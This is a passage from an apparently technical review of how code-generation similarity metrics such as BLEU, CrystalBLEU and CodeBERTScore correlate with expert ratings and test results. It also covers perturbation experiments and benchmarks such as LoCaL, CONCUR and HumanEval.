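The text metrics had only a weak connection with any of the three scales, and RUBY had a somewhat closer one with agreement and use. The analysis measured this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For most metrics it was between 0.11 and 0.16, and for RUBY between 0.16 and 0.27. These values look tiny next to a correlation, but the scales differ. If two quantities jointly follow a bell curve, their mutual information is

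$$I=-\tfrac12\ln(1-r^2)$$

and the two ranges correspond to correlations of about 0.45 to 0.53 and 0.53 to 0.64. The conversion is rough, since ratings on five levels do not follow a bell curve. Still, it suggests that the metrics did about as well here as in the studies that report moderate correlations.

### Driving scenarios, by model and by program

The driving-simulation study by Bauerfeind and colleagues gives correlations at both levels from the same 11 experts. Its five models wrote 150 programs for 30 descriptions, but the experts rated only the 90 that produced a simulation: 23 from the larger Qwen model, 21 from the smaller one, 20 from GPT-4o, 15 from Claude and 11 from Gemini. The last column is the 95% interval for the Pearson correlation across single programs:

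| | Pearson, models | Spearman, models | Pearson, programs | Spearman, programs | Interval, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit similarity | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.45 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.02 to 0.39 |
| BLEU | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.03 to 0.45 |
| ChrF | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.14 to 0.52 |

The study recommends edit similarity as the text metric, but it is ahead only at the model level, where there are five data points. ChrF is best across programs, with the highest correlation in 93% of 100,000 bootstrap samples, which makes it the better supported choice. It was also the best of the older metrics on CoNaLa.

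Bauerfeind and colleagues report that edit similarity's lead at the model level is significant, with p-values below 0.05 against BLEU, CrystalBLEU and the share of programs that yield a simulation (the simulation rate). This is hard to reconcile with only five data points. In the paper's printed averages, edit similarity and the simulation rate correlate at about 0.72, so the Williams test gives a $t$ of about 1.1, below the 2.9 needed for significance. Against BLEU, the lead is only 0.03, and the test could reach significance only if the two metrics correlated above 0.998 across the five models. The calculation may have used a sample size larger than five.

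Noisy ratings can't explain the low correlations across programs. After the most extreme 7% of the experts' scores had been pulled in towards the rest, the scores had a reliability of 0.87 by Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of consistency. With that reliability, a metric could reach a correlation of 0.93 with the scores.

The missing 60 programs matter more. The experts gave the five models' programs a total of 693 out of 1,500 points, with failed programs scoring 0. The 90 programs that ran therefore averaged 7.7 out of 10, so most of them were fairly good. With the failures included as 0, the standard deviation of all 150 scores would be about 4 points. If it was about 2 points among the 90 rated programs, the standard correction for restricted range raises ChrF's correlation from 0.34 to about 0.6 for all 150, close to its 0.635 on CoNaLa. This assumes that failed programs also look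 much less like the reference. The true figure could be lower, because one misspelled name can stop a simulation even when the rest of the program closely matches the reference.

Differences in task difficulty alone, however, may have raised the pooled correlations. The experts gave the models 337 of 500 possible points on easy descriptions and 120 on hard ones, and the hard ones also have longer references, which are harder to match. With at most five programs per description, and often only two or three, the study could hardly have measured agreement within tasks. Bauerfeind and colleagues advise against automatic scoring on small datasets and consider their own 30 descriptions too few.

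### Theorems in Lean

In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, code can compile and still state the wrong theorem. In *SHADOWBENCH*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate 178 advanced theorems and their proofs into Lean. Two mathematicians then judged whether each translation that compiled stated the intended theorem, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-235B, which are much newer than the models that generated the code for the CoNaLa ratings.

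The experts judged only 17.8% of the translations that compiled to be correct. Counting any BLEU score above 0.1 as a pass matched their judgements 55.0% of the time, while rejecting every translation would have matched them 82.2% of the time. Of the translations that passed, 23.4% were correct, only slightly more than the 17.8% overall. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.15 between passing and being judged correct.

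Han and colleagues repeated the comparison on ProofNet, a set of shorter undergraduate theorems, with output from a small Llama model. BLEU's agreement with the experts rose to 80% because all the translations passed its threshold and 80% of them were correct, so the metric was no more informative than before. Reports of percentage agreement should therefore include the share of correct programs. On the harder set, a check in Lean agreed with the experts 98.8% of the time. It tests whether the translation implies a list of known consequences of the theorem and follows from them.

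### Class diagrams, games and repositories

Designs for larger programs test structural metrics better than one-line answers do because they have more structure. For *OODEval*, Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 940 class diagrams by undergraduates, along with the instructors' grades. They converted the diagrams, most of which were images, into the text format PlantUML. Their metric, CLUE, pairs each class in the reference with the most similar class in the student's design, then does the same for attributes, methods and relationships. Similar names count as partial matches. CLUE's scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.59 with the grades, which Xiao and colleagues report is significantly higher than for the other metrics they tried.

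The 940 diagrams come from four assignments with average grades between 79 and 83 out of 100, so differences between assignments can add little to the correlation, unlike in the driving study. But students' mistakes may differ from those of AI models. CLUE also has 15 adjustable weights, and it ignores anything superfluous in a design because it divides only by the number of elements in the reference.

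For whole applications, recent studies compare people's ratings with the verdicts of language models or other automatic evaluators instead of with similarity metrics. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), three graduate students scored 200 generated repositories from 0 to 100. Their average scores correlated with a model judge's scores at 0.37 for similarity of meaning, 0.38 for similarity of the programming interface and 0.47 for design quality. But the raters agreed little with each other. The reliability of a single rater was 0.24, 0.32 and 0.37 on the three scales, so the average of three raters would have a reliability of about 0.49, 0.59 and 0.64. Correcting for this noise raises the correlations to about 0.53, 0.50 and 0.59. Much of the model judge's apparent weakness is therefore due to the difficulty of grading a whole repository consistently.

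Clear criteria seem to improve agreement between automatic scores and human ratings. In *Spec2Game* (2026), five people assessed 585 computer games that models had built from detailed specifications. They rated whether games met their specifications on the same scale from 0 to 2 as the automatic evaluator, and the Spearman correlation between their ratings and its scores was 0.78 across 243 games. For visual quality and feedback to the player, the questions to the raters only partly matched the evaluator's, and the correlation was 0.56 across 295 games.

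### The results side by side

The coefficients in the last column are comparable only within a row, because the formula, the level and the range of quality all differ:

| Study | Task | Raters | Level | Coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Java to C#, 375 methods per system | 1 developer | Programs of one system | Spearman | BLEU 0.52 to 0.66, RUBY 0.75 to 0.82 |
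| Zhou and colleagues | One-line Python (CoNaLa) | About 4.5 per snippet | Same question | Kendall | CodeBLEU 0.35, BLEU 0.37, ChrF 0.47, CodeBERTScore 0.52 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Same ratings | Same | Pooled programs | Pearson | CodeBLEU 0.54, BLEU 0.60, ChrF 0.64, CodeBERTScore 0.67 |
| *MATCH* | Same ratings | Same | Single programs | Kendall | CodeBLEU 0.26, CodeBERTScore 0.58 |
| Ratings on three scales, 2022 | Short Python answers, 614 | 43 users | Pooled programs | Mutual information | Most metrics 0.11 to 0.16, RUBY 0.16 to 0.27 |
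| Bauerfeind and colleagues | Driving scenarios in Scenic | 11 experts | 5 models | Pearson | ChrF and BLEU 0.81, edit similarity 0.85 |
| Bauerfeind and colleagues | Same, 90 programs that ran | Same | Pooled programs | Pearson | BLEU 0.25, edit similarity 0.26, ChrF 0.34 |
| Han and colleagues | Theorems in Lean | 2 mathematicians | Single programs | Share of equal verdicts | BLEU 55% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Students' class diagrams, 940 | Instructors | Pooled designs | Pearson | CLUE 0.59 |
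| *ICAE-Bench* | Repositories, 200 | 3 graduate students | Pooled programs | Pearson | Model judge 0.37 to 0.47 |
| *Spec2Game* | Computer games, 243 and 295 | 5 annotators | Pooled programs | Spearman | Automatic evaluator 0.78 and 0.56 |

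## Experiments that change the program or the reference

A correlation shows that a metric's scores and programmers' ratings rise together, but not which property of the code causes this. Bad programs often differ from the reference in many ways at once, such as names, structure and missing lines. An experiment can separate the effects of these differences by changing one property and keeping the rest the same. If a harmless change lowers the score, or a harmful one doesn't, the metric depends on something other than what the raters judge.

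Each row below compares the one-line reference function for the mean of a list, `return sum(xs) / len(xs)`, with a version that has one change. Every symbol counts as a separate token, and CodeBLEU uses its recommended weights.

| Change | Still correct? | BLEU | Edit similarity | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/` becomes `*` | No | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| `xs` becomes `values` everywhere | Yes | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
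| No spaces around `/` | Yes | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |

Renaming the variable lowers all three metrics more than breaking the function does, mainly because the name occurs twice and the operator once. Removing the spaces doesn't change BLEU here, but BLEU would fall to 0 if the code were split only at spaces.

Experiments like this prove that a metric can fail in a particular way. How often this happens in practice depends on how often models produce that kind of difference.

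### Scrambled programs with the same BLEU

Tran and colleagues scrambled the C# methods that mppSMT had translated from Java, using a technique that Callison-Burch and colleagues had devised for natural-language translations. They cut the candidate wherever two neighbouring tokens are not neighbours in the reference, then rearranged the pieces. This cannot lower the BLEU score, because every n-gram that BLEU counts as a match lies within a single piece. Against the reference "A B C D", the candidate "A B E C D" splits into three pieces, which can be arranged in six orders. A method of 50 tokens in which 40 of the 49 neighbouring pairs match splits into ten pieces, with about 3.6 million possible orders.

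On the same 375 methods, the average BLEU score was identical before and after scrambling, while the developer's average score fell from 0.88 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about one step on the original scale from 0 to 4, although the paper reports a fall of nearly two. Another table in the paper gives the unscrambled methods an average of 0.914, which would make the fall slightly larger. A translation identical to the reference is a single piece and can't be scrambled, which may be why the average did not fall further.

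RUBY, the structural metric from the same paper, fell by 0.258, almost exactly as much as the developer's scores. But a metric can detect scrambling without using trees or graphs. When "C D E A B" replaces "A B E C D", ROUGE-L drops from 0.89 to 0.44, and a similarity based on token edit distance drops from 0.8 to 0. The result is therefore evidence against metrics that ignore order, but it doesn't favor structural metrics in particular. The scrambling is also extreme. In the example that Tran and colleagues print, the method's name ends up on the last line and the loop header is scrambled. No competent model writes code like that, so BLEU's failure here is a poor guide to how it ranks real models.

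### Correct programs with low scores

The opposite failure occurs in the same data, in the correct translation that scored only 0.4 on BLEU. Its loop uses an index instead of the reference's foreach, and its spacing also differs. Recomputing BLEU with every symbol as its own token removes the effect of spacing and gives a score of about 0.64. The loop therefore accounts for about 0.36 of the lost 0.6, and the spacing for the other 0.24.

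Ren and colleagues give two examples in which only variable names differ from the reference. One is the function for the mean that returns the wrong variable, with a BLEU of 95.47 and a tree match of 100. In the other, a local variable has a different name throughout, which does no harm. Its BLEU is 75.71. CodeBLEU raises this to 88.04, because the tree and data-flow matches are both 100. (The caption gives 68.14 and 83.97 instead, apparently from another version of the example.)

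CodeBLEU therefore removes about half of the penalty for a harmless name, but the incorrect function may still score higher. If the incorrect function's keyword-weighted match is also above 95, its equally weighted CodeBLEU score would drop below 88 only if its data-flow match fell to about 60.

### CrystalBLEU and distinguishability

Unrelated Java programs have a lot of text in common, such as `public static void` or `) {`. Eghbali and Pradel (2022), in *CrystalBLEU*, argue that these trivially shared n-grams make it hard for BLEU to separate similar programs from programs that are merely in the same language. Their metric leaves them out:

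1. Collect all runs of one to four tokens from a large body of code in the language.
2. List the $k$ most frequent ones, usually 500. Call this list $S_k$.
3. Compute BLEU as usual, but ignore everything on the list, both in the matches and in the totals.

The precision for n-grams of length $n$ becomes

$$p_n=\frac{\sum_{g\notin S_k}\min\left(\text{count}_C(g),\,\text{count}_R(g)\right)}{\sum_{g\notin S_k}\text{count}_C(g)}$$

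where $C$ is the candidate, $R$ the reference and $g$ an n-gram. According to Bauerfeind and colleagues, the inventors found values of $k$ between 100 and 1,000 to work best for Java and C++. Naik used only 50.

Removing common tokens does not help with the two candidates for the mean. If the list of removed tokens contains `return`, the dot and both brackets, the wrong candidate, `sum(xs) * len(xs)`, matches the reference on four of its five remaining tokens, so its single-token precision falls from 0.90 to 0.80. The correct one, `statistics.mean(xs)`, matches on one of three and falls from 0.57 to 0.33, because most of the tokens it shared with the reference were on the list.

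To evaluate the metric, Eghbali and Pradel defined its *distinguishability*:

$$d=\frac{\text{average score of pairs that do the same thing}}{\text{average score of pairs that do different things}}$$

A metric that can't separate the two groups has a $d$ of 1. They took programs from ShareCode, a site for programming competitions, and counted two programs as equivalent if both passed the tests for the same problem. Pairs from different problems served as the non-equivalent group. Across their datasets, CrystalBLEU separated similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times as well as BLEU and an earlier BLEU variant for code. Zhou and colleagues repeated the ShareCode test on 6,958 programs for 278 problems:

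| Distinguishability | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| BLEU | 2.36 | 2.51 |
| CrystalBLEU | 5.96 | 6.94 |
| CodeBERTScore | 9.56 | 9.13 |

Although their own metric ranked first, Zhou and colleagues advise against using the ratio $d$ because anyone can inflate it. If all equivalent pairs score 0.9 and all others 0.8, $d$ is 1.125. Raising every score to the tenth power increases $d$ to 3.2, and raising it to the fiftieth increases $d$ to 361, without changing the pairs' ranking. They used this method to increase CodeBERTScore's ratio to 120,000.

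Even the 9.56 in the table probably comes from rescaling. Unrelated Java programs have an average CodeBERTScore of 0.78 and no score exceeds 1, so the ratio of the original scores could hardly be above 1.28. The rescaling, which Zhou and colleagues call cosmetic, moves the average for unrelated pairs close to 0, and dividing by such a small number gives a large ratio.

### Programs that look alike but behave differently

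The ratio also depends on which non-equivalent pairs one chooses. Solutions to two different problems usually look different, so a metric can separate them without detecting any errors. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, tested this by changing only that group. Their equivalent pairs were 100 slow Python programs, each with a faster version of the same program. For the non-equivalent group they first paired solutions to different problems, as in the original test. Then they replaced these with mutants, copies of the slow programs with one small change, such as a deleted operator, and kept only mutants whose output differed from the original's on all of the roughly 1,000 inputs they tried. The averages over ten repetitions were:

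| | Score, slow and fast version | Score, different problems | Score, mutants | $d$, different problems | $d$, mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 2.97 | 0.51 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 8.60 | 0.40 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 0.90 |

CrystalBLEU drops from the highest ratio to the lowest. Its advantage was distinguishing programs that solve different problems, which helps little when scoring candidates that all attempt the same problem.

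The first column of scores also shows how much a score depends on the choice of reference. A candidate identical to the slow program would score 1 if that program were the reference. With the fast version as the reference, the same candidate would score about 0.49 on CodeBLEU and 0.39 on CrystalBLEU, although its output would be just as correct.

In another test, Dristi and Dwyer used 1,000 pairs of programs, each with a slow and a fast version that behave the same. A metric of correctness should give all the pairs about the same score, but the scores rose with surface similarity, measured as the average of edit similarity and a comparison of syntax trees. The Spearman correlation was 0.88 for CodeBERTScore, 0.87 for CodeBLEU and 0.59 for CrystalBLEU. Some correlation is expected for CodeBLEU because it also compares syntax trees. The CodeBERTScore result is more informative because that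 metric compares vectors from a neural network, a form of soft matching that should allow for different wording, yet its score still closely followed surface similarity.

Dristi and Dwyer turned these ideas into LoCaL (Looks Can Lie), a set of 3,117 Python code pairs chosen to make the metrics fail. It has 2,652 mutants, which look very much like their originals (similarity 0.92) but return the same output on only 9% of inputs. The other 465 are optimised versions, which look less alike (0.64) but agree on 98.5% of inputs. The average gap between score and true agreement was 0.80 for CodeBLEU, 0.79 for CodeBERTScore and 0.73 for CrystalBLEU. Giving every pair a score of 0 would have produced a smaller average gap, 0.23, because most of the pairs are broken mutants.

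No programmers rated these pairs, and programmers might not have agreed with the labels. One mutant is a palindrome check in which `!=` has become `==`, so it gives the wrong answer almost every time. Its surface similarity to the original is 0.99 and its functional similarity is 0. A rater asked whether the two functions do the same thing would say no, but on Evtikhiev and colleagues' helpfulness scale the mutant could get 3 out of 4, like the faulty mean. The mutants are strong evidence against using similarity metrics to measure correctness, but weaker evidence against using them to measure how much work a candidate saves.

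### Renaming, reformatting and rewriting

Students who plagiarize a program may change anything from its comments to its logic, so plagiarism provides a graded series of changes. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (Ebrahim and Joy, 2026) tests code metrics on pairs of Java programs, some copied and others written independently. It reports the chance that a randomly chosen copied pair scores higher than a randomly chosen independent pair, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Unlike distinguishability, this measure stays the same when all scores are raised to a power.

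| Change in the copy | CodeBLEU | CrystalBLEU | RUBY | CodeBERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, spacing | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.835 |
| Names | 0.974 | 0.930 | 0.955 | 0.453 |
| Declarations added, removed or reordered | 0.948 | 0.955 | 0.941 | 0.508 |
| Functions split, merged or given other parameters | 0.783 | 0.811 | 0.766 | 0.546 |
| Loops and conditions replaced by equivalents | 0.699 | 0.745 | 0.711 | 0.521 |
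| Decision logic rewritten | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.651 | 0.423 |

Renaming and reordering have a limited effect on the first three metrics. A copy with new names still resembles its original more than an independent solution does. The scores drop sharply only when someone reorganises functions or rewrites loops.

A metric that scores copies above independent solutions is good for catching plagiarism but bad for scoring generated code. Most of the independent pairs come from ConPlag, a collection of contest submissions that had all passed the contest's tests, so a measure of correctness would give them the same scores as the copies. The 0.974 in the table means that an independent, accepted solution nearly always gets a lower CodeBLEU score than a copy with the names changed. A model is at the same disadvantage when its solutions take a different approach from the reference.

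CodeBERTScore separates the two groups poorly, but not because it detects that both are correct. Ebrahim and Joy found that it scored both copied and independent pairs above 0.99. Its apparent drop from 0.835 to 0.453 under renaming may be due as much to differences between the collections as to the changed names. Of the 65 pairs with changed names, 57 come from a collection of short classroom exercises, while most of the independent pairs are long contest programs.

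Comments affect scores even though they don't change what a program does. After Ebrahim and Joy stripped comments, extra blank space and import lines from all programs, CrystalBLEU's separation of renamed copies rose from 0.930 to 0.986 and CodeBERTScore's from 0.453 to 0.678. A generated program with long explanatory comments would lose points against an uncommented reference, though a programmer might well prefer the commented version.

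*CreativeBench* (2026), a benchmark for creativity in programming, measured the same effect for a neural network that turns a whole program into a single vector. Different models' solutions to the same task were 0.0813 apart on average. Renaming one variable moved a program's vector by 0.0008, or 1% of that distance, and reformatting moved it by 0.0045, or 6%. Lengthening the comments from 184 to 801 characters moved it by 0.0333, or 41%. The paper treats its measure as stable under such edits, which is true for names and formatting but doubtful for long comments.

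Adding code that doesn't affect what a program does can also greatly change a neural network's output. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, a study from 2026, tested trained detectors that classify whether two programs do the same thing. One of them uses CodeBERT, the network behind CodeBERTScore. On one dataset, reordering code lowered this detector's $F_1$ score by 0.12 points out of 100, replacing parts of the code with equivalents lowered it by 29, and adding redundant code lowered it by 74. Across detectors, the median loss from inserting extra declarations grew from 1.9 points after one round to 27 after four. A detector that gives a yes-or-no answer may be more fragile than a graded score, so these losses don't carry over directly to CodeBERTScore.

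### Long programs, shared templates and other languages

CodeBERTScore can process at most 512 tokens of a program and ignores the rest, so errors in the ignored part don't affect the score. The ConPlag programs average 1,085 tokens, and 743 of them exceed the limit. The other metrics have no such limit, but they also seem less accurate on longer programs. Dristi and Dwyer examined each metric's 100 worst errors and found that the metrics did worst on complete programs, not single functions.

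Contest programmers often paste the same prepared code into every submission. ConPlag comes in versions with and without these templates, so their effect can be measured on the same pairs of programs. Removing the templates raised the separation of copied from independent pairs from 0.752 to 0.839 for CodeBLEU and from 0.770 to 0.887 for CrystalBLEU. CrystalBLEU gained more even though it is designed to disregard standard code, so its list of the most frequent n-grams evidently misses much of what a template contains. Shared code also matters when evaluating generated programs if the model and the reference must both start from the same framework, as in the Hearthstone classes.

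The programming language can change the results even when the problems stay the same. Zhou and colleagues compared metric scores with test results for programs that the same Codex model generated for HumanEval's problems in four languages. BLEU's Kendall correlation with passing the tests was 0.48 in Java, 0.39 in Python, 0.25 in JavaScript and 0.11 in C++. CrystalBLEU's fell from 0.47 in Java to 0.05 in C++, where it was nearly useless for finding the correct programs among several attempts at the same problem. However, its distinguishability, or ability to separate programs for different problems, was higher in C++ than in Java.

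### How common such programs are

Some of the failures also occur with programs that models wrote. In one HumanEval problem, the task is to count how often a substring occurs in a string, including overlaps, so that "aa" occurs three times in "aaaa". One candidate moves ahead by the length of the substring after each match and wrongly returns 2, yet METEOR scores it higher than a candidate that moves ahead by one character and correctly returns 3.

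Dristi and Dwyer give a rough estimate of how often surface similarity and behaviour disagree, using 854 Python pairs from older test sets for metrics. No pair had a surface similarity of at least 0.90 and the same output on at most 10% of inputs. However, 6.9% had a surface similarity of at most 0.65 and the same output on at least 90% of inputs. In this sample, underrating correct programs was therefore a more common risk than overrating incorrect near-copies.

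The balance is probably different in tasks where the input already contains most of the answer. In bug fixing, the most common output may be a program that is almost identical to the reference but still has the bug. The high BLEU scores and low ratings in the study by Ren and colleagues suggest this.

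## Similarity scores compared with test results

Many studies check code metrics against test results instead of programmers' ratings, mainly because tests take less work. Once the tests are written, a computer can label thousands of programs in minutes and repeat this for every new model.

A program that is nearly right still fails its tests, so a metric that rates it highly agrees less with the tests, even if a programmer would find the program helpful. Tests also don't measure style. *Benchmarking the Titans* (2026) covers four models and 85 C# problems, and finds a correlation of only 0.075 between passing the tests and a combined score for code quality. With 340 programs, that is indistinguishable from 0. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) finds some connection between test results and style, but concludes that neither can replace the other. A metric that is sensitive to names and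 layout therefore agrees less with tests, even when programmers care about those things.

The survey *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026) describes BLEU and CodeBLEU as increasingly marginal in code generation research, but Dristi and Dwyer counted 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU in their evaluations.

### Codex's programs in four languages

In the 2021 paper that introduced HumanEval, Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for all the solutions written by their largest Codex model, and plotted the scores of passing and failing solutions separately for four randomly chosen problems. The two distributions overlapped heavily. Because a failing solution must behave differently from the reference on some input, they concluded that a higher BLEU score may not mean that more programs are correct. They gave no correlation, and plots for four problems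 can't show how much the scores overlap in general.

The comparison by Zhou and colleagues of Codex's programs in four languages does give correlations, and it covers more metrics than BLEU and CrystalBLEU. The values of Kendall's $\tau$ were:

| | Java | Python | JavaScript | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERTScore | 0.553 | 0.422 | 0.319 | 0.327 |
| METEOR | 0.558 | 0.418 | 0.324 | 0.301 |
| ChrF | 0.532 | 0.394 | 0.302 | 0.319 |
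| BLEU | 0.481 | 0.393 | 0.248 | 0.112 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.496 | 0.366 | 0.261 | 0.175 |

The comparison excludes ties, so each pair consists of one passing and one failing solution to the same problem. In Python, the passing solution scores higher in 71% of pairs with CodeBERTScore, 70% with BLEU and 68% with CodeBLEU. In C++, it scores higher in 56% of pairs with BLEU, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

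These figures are consistent with the overlap that Chen and colleagues saw. If the scores of passing and failing programs form two bell curves of equal width, and a passing program scores higher than a failing one 70% of the time, the curves share about 71% of their area.

CodeBERTScore has little advantage here. METEOR does slightly better in Java and JavaScript, even though Zhou and colleagues tuned only CodeBERTScore, their own metric. Part of the difference between languages may come from the reference solutions. The translated problems had none in Java, JavaScript or C++, so Zhou and colleagues took them from a separate project. *MATCH* repeats the comparison with the same Codex model and finds that CodeBLEU does slightly better than BLEU in Python, so the order of these two is uncertain.

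### Ten models on two benchmarks

Naik tested the metrics in 2024 on ten models, from CodeLlama to GPT-4. The problems came from HumanEval and from MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, which has 257 problems in the version used and only three tests per problem. Each model wrote one program per problem, which makes 4,210 programs in all. The point-biserial correlations with passing the tests were:

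| | Correlation with passing |
|---|---|
| Edit similarity | 0.186 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.162 |
| BERTScore | 0.103 |

CodeBERTScore is based on BERTScore, a general-purpose metric. All three correlations are weak, though far too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size. If the scores form bell curves, a correlation of 0.162 means that a passing program scores higher than a failing one about 59% of the time, compared with the 71% that Zhou and colleagues found in Python.

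Several differences between the two studies could explain this gap. Zhou and colleagues compared solutions to the same problem by one model. Naik pooled all problems and models, so a program could score low because its problem had an unusual reference. Tuning on HumanEval may also have raised Zhou and colleagues' result.

CodeBERTScore agreed much better with edit similarity, which is based on a count of changed characters, than with the tests. Kendall's $\tau$ between the two metrics was 0.72, which means that they put about 86% of pairs in the same order. Naik concludes that CodeBERTScore is unreliable for correctness but could serve as a measure of editing effort. The second claim depends on treating edit similarity as the measure of effort. Edit similarity compares a program with one particular reference, but a programmer would stop editing at the nearest program that works. For example,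 the correct `statistics.mean(xs)` needs no editing, yet its edit similarity to `sum(xs) / len(xs)` was only 0.58.

Naik also tested how CodeBERTScore reacts to new names, which don't affect what a program does:

| Change | Average score | Kendall's $\tau$ with the original scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.879 | |
| Generic variable names in the candidate | 0.847 | 0.81 |
| Generic variable names in the reference | 0.842 | 0.82 |
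| Generic variable names in both | 0.904 | 0.81 |
| Same function name in both | 0.881 | 0.93 |
| Different function names | 0.872 | 0.92 |

Naik considers the metric robust because the order of the programs changed little, with a $\tau$ of 0.81, which means that only about one pair in ten switched places. But this test renamed the variables in every candidate, whereas in a real comparison one model may choose different names from another. The loss of 0.032 from renaming the candidate's variables is larger than the 0.027 gap between GPT-4 and CodeQwen on HumanEval.

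### Why model rankings agree better than single programs

Naik reports correlations across single programs but also prints each model's averages, from which one can calculate the correlations across models. The last row below contains these calculated values, which are not in the paper:

| | HumanEval, pass rate | Edit similarity | CodeBERTScore | MBPP, pass rate | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
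| GPT-4 | 66.5% | 0.499 | 0.857 | 80.2% | 0.458 |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 65.2% | 0.459 | 0.830 | 61.9% | 0.474 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 59.8% | 0.459 | 0.832 | 36.6% | 0.352 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7% | 0.456 | 0.838 | 78.6% | 0.426 |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 54.3% | 0.440 | 0.809 | 52.9% | 0.383 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 50.0% | 0.369 | 0.799 | 49.4% | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8% | 0.377 | 0.800 | 45.1% | 0.357 |
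| StarChat2 15B | 36.6% | 0.191 | 0.500 | 53.3% | 0.353 |
| WizardCoder 13B | 2.4% | 0.255 | 0.737 | 1.2% | 0.237 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 1.8% | 0.221 | 0.705 | 2.7% | 0.239 |
| *Pearson correlation with pass rate* | | *0.85* | *0.52* | | *0.81* |

Edit similarity has a correlation of 0.85 with the pass rate across models on HumanEval, but only 0.186 with passing across individual programs from both benchmarks. These figures can both be true because individual programs vary much more than model averages. A program either passes or fails, so test results have a standard deviation of about 0.50, compared with 0.23 for the ten pass rates on HumanEval. The models' average edit similarities have a standard deviation of 0.11. Naik does not give this figure for individual programs, but for ChrF, which has a similar average, it is 0.205.

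Suppose that edit similarity is also about that variable, and that it is completely useless for telling which of a model's own programs pass. Better models would still have higher averages, and this alone would produce a correlation across all the HumanEval programs of

$$0.85\times\frac{0.226}{0.497}\times\frac{0.106}{0.205}\approx 0.20$$

The fractions are the standard deviations across models divided by those across programs, first for the test results and then for edit similarity. The same calculation for both benchmarks together gives 0.18, close to the 0.186 that Naik measured. If edit similarity had a standard deviation of 0.25, higher than ChrF's, the result would be 0.15, which would leave room for a little agreement within models. Most of the weak correlation across programs therefore seems to come from differences between models. Edit similarity would be of very little help in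 identifying which of GPT-4's answers are correct.

The model-level correlation of 0.85 is uncertain because it is based on only ten models, three of which look abnormal. Its 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.96. CodeLlama passed only 1.8% of HumanEval's problems, but Liu, Xia and colleagues measured 42.7% for a CodeLlama model of the same size in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). Naik's prompts or method of extracting code from the answers probably did not suit CodeLlama, and perhaps not WizardCoder either. StarChat2's CodeBERTScore of 0.500 on HumanEval is lower than expected even for unrelated programs, so many of its answers may have been empty and scored 0.

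StarChat2 alone accounts for the apparent gap between the two metrics. Without it, edit similarity and CodeBERTScore both have a correlation of 0.97 with the pass rate. Among the seven models that seem to have worked normally, the correlation is 0.91 for edit similarity and 0.88 for CodeBERTScore. Both metrics therefore put these models in roughly the same order as the tests did.

Even so, ranking models by edit similarity can produce large errors. On MBPP, CodeGemma had the lowest edit similarity of the ten models, although it solved nearly half the problems. CodeLlama had slightly higher edit similarity but solved only 2.7%. CodeQwen had the highest edit similarity, but GPT-4 solved 18 percentage points more of the problems.

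### Newer models

In *CONCUR*, the largest comparison with recent models, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write Java programs for 115 problems in which several threads run at the same time. Ordinary tests often miss errors in such programs, because a program may fail only when its threads run in a particular order. Huang and colleagues instead used Java PathFinder, which tries the possible orders up to a limit and reports crashes, deadlocks (threads that wait for each other forever) and race conditions (threads that access the same data without coordination).

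They compared these results with CodeBLEU, using only its syntax-tree and data-flow parts. Correct programs had a median score of 0.536, somewhat higher than the median for incorrect ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped substantially. Across the 23 models, the published averages give a Pearson correlation of 0.72 between CodeBLEU and the pass rate, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.87. As in Naik's data, agreement with test results was moderate to strong across models but weak across individual programs.

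Much of that 0.72 comes from the wide range of models. CodeBLEU hardly distinguishes the three best:

| | Pass rate | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 0.576 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8% | 0.579 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 0.574 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.6% | 0.514 |
| Zephyr 7B | 3.5% | 0.531 |

Zephyr, a small general-purpose model, scored higher than Llama 3.3 but solved only 4 of the 115 problems, compared with 57.

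Processing the output can also distort a similarity score. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark in which models fill gaps in existing code, limits how many lines of an answer count. The smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model often produced long, degenerate answers, and the limit cut them down to a short, tidy beginning, so its edit similarity was unusually high for its pass rate. In *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026), a CodeBERT similarity score had almost no correlation with any of the other measures, including pass@1 and how closely the simulation's results matched the expected ones.

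### Tests that accept wrong programs

Test results are an imperfect standard because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. One HumanEval problem asks for the sorted elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. ChatGPT's solution sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which doesn't preserve order in Python. The solution passed all of HumanEval's tests for the problem because the order happened to come out right. Liu and colleagues exposed the error by using `[6,8,1]` for both lists.

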